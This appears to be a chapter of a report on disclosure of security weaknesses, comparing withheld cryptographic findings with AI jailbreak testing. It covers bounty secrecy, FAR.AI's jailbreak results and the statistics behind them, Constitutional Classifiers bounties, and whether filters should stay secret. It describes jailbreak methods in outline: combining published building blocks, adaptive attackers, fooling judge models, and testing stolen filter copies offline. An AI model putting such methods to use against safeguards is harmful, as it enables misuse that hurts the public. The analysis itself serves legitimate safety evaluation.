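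### The unpublished discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". These warnings could be rare because such discoveries are rare, or because the agency seldom mentions them.

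A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice results. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

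On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed", and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They added that they are "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

Outsiders have been guessing at the rest. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several of the guesses:

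- The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the discovery affects both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main public-key methods on today's web.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, suspected an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. He inferred this from which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out.
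- Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, reported hearing from a reliable source that one of those curves was broken, in the cryptographer's sense of the word.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

Valsorda's inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance tells operators of classified systems to remove several methods not currently approved for those systems, and does not say that any of them is weaker than before. An engineer who searched the literature on 5 December for attacks on any of these schemes would have found nothing about the discovery.

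Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The history of DES makes this a reasonable question, but answering it requires access to classified information.

The secrecy has begun to affect the search for attacks too. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's pause began in October. The agency is reportedly considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

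Anthropic and OpenAI have announced stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The best new tools for finding weaknesses may therefore be unavailable to the academics who would publish what they found.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, defends waiting before telling the public. A mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break an encryption standard, and Knodel describes ten days of rumours that made it seem as if one had been broken. Soghoian worries that official silence also causes panic, and that a rushed change of encryption costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems.

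How much a publication delay affects the public record depends largely on whether the delay ends. CIRG had two weeks to check Anthropic's lattice results before their release, and the public record was complete afterward. Nobody has given a date for releasing the other discoveries.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue for continuing to search for attacks. They cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, who maintains that stress-testing strengthens cryptography and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). The companies also write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". People outside the companies can share that trust only if they learn how the attempts turned out.

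### The terms for testing a safeguard

Academics who test AI safeguards want publications too, and many do publish jailbreaks. But they face more obstacles than cryptographers do. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, forbids jailbreaking its products without authorisation. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such rules discourage honest safety research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Academics are more exposed to these penalties than malicious users, who can open new accounts under false names, because they have to sign their papers.

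Researchers can get permission to look for attacks by joining a bounty programme, but they usually have to agree to confidentiality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biological safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. It was open to invited red-teamers and vetted applicants under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA): "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) included the same sentence and offered the same top reward for ten questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

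Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* likewise admits only people who sign "a non-disclosure agreement to protect Program confidentiality". Participants may tell others that the programme exists. The Anthropic terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted apply even to jailbreaks the company has fixed.

Agreements like these can keep failed attacks secret as well as successful ones. OpenAI's word "findings" would presumably cover a month in which 20 experts tried everything they knew and failed, a result outsiders would want to know about. The company can publish such a result, but it doesn't have to.

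People who find a jailbreak outside a bounty can still report it. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Anthropic also accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Both kinds of report go to Anthropic, which can fix the problem without telling anyone else.

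Fixes give malicious users a reason to keep jailbreaks secret. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's tests, reports that the testers mostly adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact versions that circulate widely. Someone who publishes a jailbreak may therefore lose the use of it, whereas an attack on EPBC still works after it is published. Public jailbreaks are thus probably less likely to work than the ones people keep to themselves.

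Independent testers also withhold some of what they find. Timm and colleagues published two shortened transcripts of successful jailbreaks and gave the full versions only to the companies concerned. AISI reported its universal jailbreaks without publishing the working prompts.

### The case for withholding jailbreaks

A person with no technical skill can paste a working jailbreak into a chat window, while most attacks on encryption modes require some programming and access to somebody's messages. More people can therefore use a published jailbreak to do harm, and they can do so sooner, at least until the developer blocks it. Developers of open-weight models cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

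Blocking one version of a jailbreak often doesn't stop others based on the same idea. Timm and colleagues randomly combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, taken mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. The combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Old publications were evidently still useful against new models.

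But defenders had access to the same publications. These tests produced no universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Timm and colleagues argue that the other two companies could have prevented the failures with defences that other developers already use and have described publicly. The results suggest that publishing attacks helps developers who act on them, but puts customers at risk when their developer does not.

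Secrecy makes it hard for customers and regulators to judge whether a safeguard is robust. Someone choosing a model for a biology laboratory can read that OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. To judge the safeguard by this offer, they would also need to know how many people have tried, how long they spent, and whether anyone has collected the money.

### Steps towards a fuller public record

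Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies give researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. This would mainly increase how much researchers search for attacks. A researcher who had a safe harbour but was bound by a non-disclosure agreement still could not publish.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group that included specialists in software security and law, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws. The group wanted companies to accept reports on a wide range of problems, with legal protection for those who send them. Because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's, they also called for a shared system to pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

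Safe harbours are more established for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic (2026) had closed a disclosure programme by May, and HackerOne's record of it lists the platform's general safe harbour as in force, but the field for its AI safe harbour is empty. Because the programme had stopped taking reports, the empty field is weak evidence about the company's policy elsewhere.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much closer access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded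 assessments*). The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These limits matter little if the companies remove only the wording of a jailbreak from a report, but readers need to know if an expert found one in an afternoon. OpenAI's assessors also work within agreed scopes, so a report may mention no jailbreak because the assessors were not looking for one.

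### Announcing a break without its method

A tester could announce that a safeguard failed, and how badly, while keeping the working prompts private. The announcement would need to state the model, the kind of harm, the share of requests that succeeded, the attacker's access, the effort spent, and whether the developer has since fixed the problem. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and has proposed one so that companies and governments can discuss them in consistent terms.

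Recent disclosures have differed widely in how much they revealed.

| Disclosure | Names the system? | Gives the cost of an attack? | Gives the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lattice results, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FAR.AI's tests, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro | In part |
| Weaknesses in cryptography in use, December 2026 | No | No | No |

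FAR.AI's figures let customers compare models without including a prompt that anyone could paste into Grok. The December announcements gave people a reason to replace old encryption but did not help them decide which system to replace first.

Readers cannot check this kind of announcement. Di and colleagues could correct Mitchell's 2007 attack on EPBC only because he had published every step. Cryptographers can sometimes test a claim without seeing the method, by asking a person who claims to be able to forge messages to forge one under a key that somebody else has chosen. OpenAI's bounty works in a similar way, because the company sets the questions and a contestant's prompt has to get them answered. But OpenAI also judges the answers. An outside panel could judge them instead under a confidentiality agreement, much as CIRG examined the lattice results before their release.

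Announcing a break, even without details, can also help attackers, because they learn that a search can succeed. This is a serious worry for widely used cryptography, where most people had assumed that no practical attack existed, and it may be why officials would not name the algorithms. It is a weaker reason for secrecy about jailbreaks, because AISI has already announced that it broke the safeguards of every system it tested. An attacker learns little from hearing that one more safeguard has failed, but a customer would learn much more, especially from the number of hours the break took.

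Other developers would still need the method so they could test their own models for the same weakness. They could get it privately through the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

Announcements would also mislead if companies made them only when it suited them. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, so in many places a company can probably stay silent about a jailbreak. Companies could address this by promising, before the search begins, to publish the results whatever they are. CIRG has asked AI companies for something close to this in cryptography, including reports on the systems they failed to break. OpenAI could do the same for its bounty by promising to publish, every six months, how many people had taken part, roughly how many hours they had spent, and whether anyone had won.

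## What does a test that finds no jailbreak show?

FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 and published its failed searches along with its successful ones. It found no universal jailbreak for two of the models, a nil result. Timm and colleagues describe the test in enough detail for outsiders to work out how strong that evidence of robustness is.

### How FAR.AI searched

Timm and colleagues call each attack in the test a variant. Each variant combines some of the 67 building blocks they had collected. A program generated 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500, favouring blocks that tend to work.

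To count as a universal jailbreak, a variant had to succeed on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every variant on every request would have taken too many resources, so the testers dropped weak variants early.

| Stage | Harmful requests tried in each domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
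| 1 | 8 | 4 to continue |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 to continue |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 to count as universal |

The testers applied these rules separately to each model and domain. If scoring were perfect, the first stage would miss few real jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests would fail that stage only about 3% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
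|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded none when FAR.AI tested them two weeks earlier.

The successes against Grok and Gemini are a positive control, showing that the toolkit can find jailbreaks where defences are weak. The nil results for the other two models are therefore much stronger evidence than if the toolkit had failed everywhere. But the expert's 500 failures add less than a separate search would have, because on Grok and Gemini the expert's variants did best in almost exactly the same domains as the random ones. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on the same weak points instead of finding new ones.

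### From no jailbreaks to $14,200

By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random variants is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, though many would be near-duplicates. The 300,000 estimate is approximate because FAR.AI spread its sample evenly over 23 basic strategies instead of drawing uniformly from all the combinations. Each strategy got about 43 variants, so if 2% of one strategy's variants worked, the random search would have had about a 42% chance of missing them all.

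Timm and colleagues also use the nil result to estimate what a jailbreak would cost an attacker. In simplified form, they multiply the cost of testing one variant by the average number an attacker has to test to find one that works. When no variant has worked, they assume the highest success rate consistent with the test result. At 0.3%, an attacker would need about 333 variants on average, so the published figure of more than $14,200 corresponds to about $43 per variant.

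They write that they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists. This claim is too strong because 333 is only the average number of variants an attacker would need to try. At a success rate of 0.3% per variant, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100 variants, for about $4,300.

The figure also depends more on the size of the test than on the model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 figure for biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak in either, although both were cheap to break in the other four domains. Timm and colleagues also give the same figure whether or not the attacker screens out weak variants early. In the cyber domain, where they had successes to calculate from, screening cut the estimated cost of breaking Gemini from $6,200 to $581. An attacker who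 screens could probably test 333 variants for much less than $14,200.

The prices are more useful for comparing models. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind them, the amounts changed, but Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest.

### What the automatic scorer missed

A program classified each reply as a successful or failed jailbreak. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked its accuracy by reading 600 replies. The program had counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks.

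These misses probably made the test much stricter than its 75% threshold suggests. If the program missed 23.6% of every variant's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the program missed 20 of 60 true jailbreaks, even a variant that worked on every request would score 67% on average and usually fail. The program cannot have missed quite the same share for every variant, because ten of the expert's variants passed in biology against Grok 4.3, an older model. Still, some variants that worked on 80% or 90% of requests may not have been counted.

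The true miss rate may also be higher than 23.6%. All the real jailbreaks in the sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI had deliberately sampled those two models' replies so that the program had counted about half of them as successes. Of the 206 replies the program had rejected, 58 were real jailbreaks. In a run where the program rejects most replies, it could miss a larger share of the real jailbreaks.

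Nobody knows the program's miss rate for Claude or GPT models. The sample included 100 random replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after a second review the readers had found no true jailbreaks, so there was nothing for the program to miss. That result is still reassuring, because people read all 200 replies and so it doesn't depend on the program. By the rule of three, at most about 1.5% of such replies would have been jailbreaks. But both models are older than the ones in the July results.

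### Attackers who learn from the replies

FAR.AI fixed all 1,500 variants in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that use a model's replies to search for a prompt that works, because running them across so many variants and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The tests that found no jailbreak for Fable 5 and Sol therefore used the kind of attack those models were most likely to withstand.

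In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much a fixed test can miss. They had AI models attack other AI models in 21 scenarios involving agents (AI systems that carry out tasks and read outside material while doing so). Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded when they counted only the attacker's first message, but between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded when the attacker could read the replies and try for 15 rounds.

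Some of that increase may come simply from having more tries. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. But a real attacker also gets more tries, so a test limited to one message would still be misleading. The choice of attacker mattered too, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

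In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

FAR.AI's test did not find the universal jailbreak for cyberattacks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures suggest that this result was due in large part to the filters around the model. OpenAI reports that Sol refused 59% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI gives these numbers as evidence of better training of the model itself, so they probably leave out the filters. If so, anyone who got past Sol's filters would have faced a model that often complied.

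### What happened when people kept searching

Anthropic has repeatedly tested one family of safeguards, called Constitutional Classifiers, since 2025. These are AI models that screen conversations for harmful content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month bounty programme in which 183 people attacked a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

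Anthropic then opened a week-long public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

The second result hardly contradicts the first. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one every 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would find none 44% of the time. The public challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after spotting an attack.

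Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The challenge's results partly support his view, since 339 people got past the first question, according to Anthropic's chart.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty tests of later versions. In that paper, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In this table, a universal jailbreak is one that answers all eight.

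| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks inputs and outputs separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Checks each output together with its input | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, in two stages to save computing | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version for public use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that none of them had yet found a universal jailbreak, and in effect calls this crucial.

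Finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the final version were no better than the earlier design, that many attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none 32% of the time. This comparison is rough because the questions and rewards changed between tests.

The finding of no universal jailbreak also depends on a demanding definition of the term. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. By that definition, a tester did find one in the final version after 30 hours, since it worked on six of the eight questions.

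According to another footnote, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Both groups attacked the same system, so the bounty participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak reflected who was searching and what tools they had.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The hours spent on a test are a poor measure of effort unless readers know who did the testing. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, but reported that some had become much harder to find. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

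Seven hours is still far less than the 3,000 that bounty participants spent on the Constitutional Classifiers prototype without success. The systems were different, but AISI's testers are specialists and may also have far better access. OpenAI describes giving them prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that they could attack the others separately. A bounty participant without this access may search for weeks and miss a weakness that AISI could find in a day.

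Ordinary attackers don't have this access either, so outsiders' failure to find a jailbreak may better predict how most of them would fare. AISI's results are better evidence of whether a weakness exists and of what a determined group might eventually find.

The 40-fold increase came from one of the most heavily defended domains. AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. More capable models were not noticeably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Finding no jailbreak for biological misuse in one model is therefore only weak evidence that the model will resist requests for help with cyberattacks, or that a more capable model will be robust.

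AISI's jailbreaks drew out information nearly as accurate as an unprotected model would give. Other jailbreaks make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues found that two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on an advanced science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it counted as successes were correct, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models improve.

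### Which jailbreaks count

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, a model for which nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had released it on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued three days later, reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release. "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak," the company wrote, adding that somebody probably would eventually.

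According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government responded with export controls, and Anthropic says it suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

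Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor, and may well be right that it gave attackers nothing new. But the government was evidently also worried about narrower jailbreaks, and thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal one did not address that worry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier before bringing the model back, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its nil result and the earlier one apply to different safeguards under the same model name.

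Sometimes people disagree about whether a jailbreak happened. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that some outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so testers need to record which model answered.

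Anthropic had changed its wording by the time of Fable 5.1. In that model's system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards, the company writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the highest of five levels in the draft scale that Anthropic proposed for cyber jailbreaks. If the system card uses the word in that sense, the statement would be true even if Anthropic had found any number of jailbreaks at the second-highest level, "high".

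The scale combines four scores: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can use it, and how easily they can obtain it. The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw. A claim that no critical jailbreak exists can therefore become true without anyone fixing the safeguard, so the claim needs a date.

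OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds of automated red-teaming. The reruns show whether the company has fixed known problems, but only the new attacks can reveal others.

### What an evaluator may claim

An evaluator who has found nothing can describe the search and say that it failed. "No known jailbreak" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to judge the result. For FAR.AI's test of Fable 5, a fuller statement would be:

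In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards then in place, through Anthropic's API. It tried 1,000 random jailbreak variants and 500 chosen by one expert, all fixed in advance. By its automatic scoring, no variant reached a 75% success rate on the harmful requests in any of five domains. The scorer missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks in a sample from two other models, and its miss rate for Fable 5 is unknown. FAR.AI did not try attacks that adjust to the model's replies. It published its methods and results but withheld some details of the jailbreaks. It showed the full report to AI companies before publication.

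A full description of the test takes more than a hundred words, but each part could change a reader's decision. A company worried about skilled attackers would see that the test left out adaptive attacks. A hospital buying a model to answer patients' questions would see that none of the five domains covers bad medical advice. Anyone considering Fable 5.1 would see that the test covered an earlier model, which matters because Anthropic has since adjusted the safeguards to block fewer harmless requests.

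Timm and colleagues gave the companies the full report partly to help them improve their defences. If a company trains its next model on the attacks in that report, and a second test with the same variants again finds no jailbreak, the result will show little more than that the company fixed the known problems.

Evaluators should also explain why they chose the attacks they did. In November 2026 UK AISI published a case study of how this choice can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

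A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a broader argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. This argument is called a safety case. UK AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 and, in May 2025, an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Timm and colleagues call their own standard only a minimum, because a full safety case also requires deep analysis of the risks and a comprehensive approach to security.

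Suppose a developer wants to argue that a model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. A test that finds no jailbreak supports one step of that argument, that people like the testers would need more than a certain amount of effort to jailbreak the model. The developer must also show that the likely attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers, and that they couldn't use a competitor's model with weaker safeguards instead. FAR.AI's test of Fable 5 could not establish either point, although FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini suggest that switching models would often work.

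In its argument for releasing Fable 5, Anthropic says it expects people to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aims to make the search difficult and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. A test that finds no jailbreak is useful evidence of how difficult the search is. To judge the rest of the argument, outsiders would need to know how long Anthropic takes to notice a working jailbreak and how much an attacker could learn before then.

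## Does public scrutiny work for AI safeguards as it does for ciphers?

Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that the design of a cipher must not need to be secret, so that an enemy who steals it gains nothing. Cryptographers later developed this into Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that designers should treat everything about a cipher except its key as public knowledge. His third rule was that users should be able to change the key easily. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, takes the two rules together to mean that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

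Most civilian ciphers are public, so outsiders can study them, but EPBC shows that they may not. When they do, their results add up over the years because the specification stays the same, cryptographers agree on what counts as a break, and anyone can check a claimed break. Di and colleagues relied on all three conditions when they corrected Mitchell's attack on EPBC. AI safeguards only partly meet these conditions.

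### Agreeing on what counts as a jailbreak

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, try to write a security game for AI systems like the ones cryptographers use. Their game needs a test, φ, for whether a result is acceptable, and they build it from two parts:

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂

Here φ₁ is true if the result is helpful, φ₂ is true if it is harmless, and φ is true only if both are. A model that refuses every request would therefore fail. But Villa and colleagues have to assume that φ exists. They can't say how to compute it, because what is helpful or harmless depends on the views of users, developers and regulators. By contrast, the receiver's own check determines whether a forgery succeeds.

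Researchers who attack image classifiers have a clear definition of success too. In a typical test, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 and wins if the classifier gives the wrong label. A computer can check both conditions, and it can search for the most damaging change better than a person can. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that a decade of research has not solved even this small problem and argue that jailbreaks are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

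One reason is that a jailbreaker may type anything, and researchers have no agreed rule for which successes count. For example, a model that repeats a harmful passage the user just typed has produced harmful text but told the user nothing new. Automated searches were also weaker than human experts at finding jailbreaks, so a defender could not rely on a program to find the worst case.

Because nobody can define harm exactly, researchers often use another language model to judge whether replies are harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that an attack that works on the target may also make the judge misclassify the reply, so the test records a successful jailbreak as a failure. If a developer uses the same judge as an output filter, the measured success rate of attacks is zero even when the defence is poor, because the judge has already classified every reply that gets through as harmless.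 Human judges only partly solve these problems, because people without expertise have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier has to get every image right while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that it is hard even to define what the model must avoid, because the same dangerous knowledge can take so many forms.

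Testers can partly avoid this difficulty by fixing their own rules in advance, as Anthropic did when it set a list of forbidden questions for its bounties. In August 2026, Timm and colleagues proposed version 1.0 of a common minimal standard for safeguards. But thresholds still differ between groups and sometimes within one paper. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives two definitions of a universal jailbreak.

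Rando and colleagues also doubted, in early 2025, that anyone could tell whether defences were getting better against the strongest attacks. That view now looks somewhat too pessimistic. The time AISI's experts needed for a jailbreak increased 40-fold, which is a measurable improvement against skilled attackers, though only in one domain.

### A target that keeps changing

Outsiders know much less about the safeguards on leading models than about any standard cipher. Anthropic has explained how it trains its Constitutional Classifiers and given examples of the rules behind them, such as allowing help with college chemistry homework, but it has not released the classifiers for others to inspect.

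The classifiers also change. According to Anthropic, the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The company announced the next generation about a year later. The thousands of hours people had spent attacking the first generation were only indirect evidence about the second.

Companies also update models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues note, so a researcher who can't reproduce a published jailbreak may not know whether the original claim was wrong or the company has fixed the problem. A mistake like Mitchell's might go undetected because the model could be gone before anyone checked. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt because its output is partly random, so one failed attempt to repeat a jailbreak is weak evidence against the original claim.

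An invented example shows how much frequent changes can weaken the evidence from a record of no published attacks. A cipher and a safeguard each start with a 50% chance of having a weakness. In each period, outsiders have an 81% chance of finding and publishing any weakness that exists, as with the heavily studied scheme earlier, but no attack appears. The cipher never changes, while the developer updates the safeguard after every period, and each update has a 20% chance of adding a new weakness. The table gives the chance that each has a weakness.

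| Periods without a published attack | Cipher | Safeguard, before its update | Safeguard, after its update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 6% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6% | 25% |

The cipher's record keeps improving, while the safeguard's levels off after about three periods. A customer who starts using the safeguard just after an update faces a 25% chance of a weakness, however long its history. The example overstates the case for the cipher, because real searches overlap, and may understate the case for the safeguard, because an update can also remove an undiscovered weakness. But it shows why "three years without a universal jailbreak" would be much weaker evidence of robustness for a product that had changed ten times than for one that had stayed the same.

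Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone can download the same file and repeat a test on it years later. That makes them the best subjects for research that builds on earlier results, but their safeguards are also the easiest for an attacker to remove.

### Should a filter's design be secret?

People in security argued about secrecy long before chatbots. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasts the sayings "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". Swire thought each was right in some circumstances and built a model to determine when each applies. One variable in the model is how much an attacker learns from each attack (Shostack + Friends, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004).

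Advocates of openness argue that more critics find more flaws, including ones the designer would never have noticed. Rando and colleagues accept that secret, complicated defences have protected users from harmful content. But they object that such defences also prevent rigorous testing, and point to earlier cases in which keeping researchers away from a system led to serious breaches. A company that hides its filter must still let customers use it, and attackers can learn something from every reply. In Swire's terms, the filter becomes less secret the more it is used.

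The argument for secrecy depends on a real difference between filters and ciphers. Anyone can practise attacking AES at home, but that doesn't reveal the key a particular bank is using. If the bank's key leaks, the bank can generate another in a fraction of a second. A filter has no key, so a prompt that got past a full copy would probably get past the original. Someone with a copy could test prompts offline, as fast as their computers allowed, without the company seeing the failed attempts. Replacing the filter would mean training a new one, which takes much longer than generating a key, and the new filter might share the old one's weaknesses if it learned from similar examples.

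Secrecy can also slow down attacks on ciphers. The wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine. British codebreakers did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors. They still broke it, and the article advises designers not to rely on secrecy.

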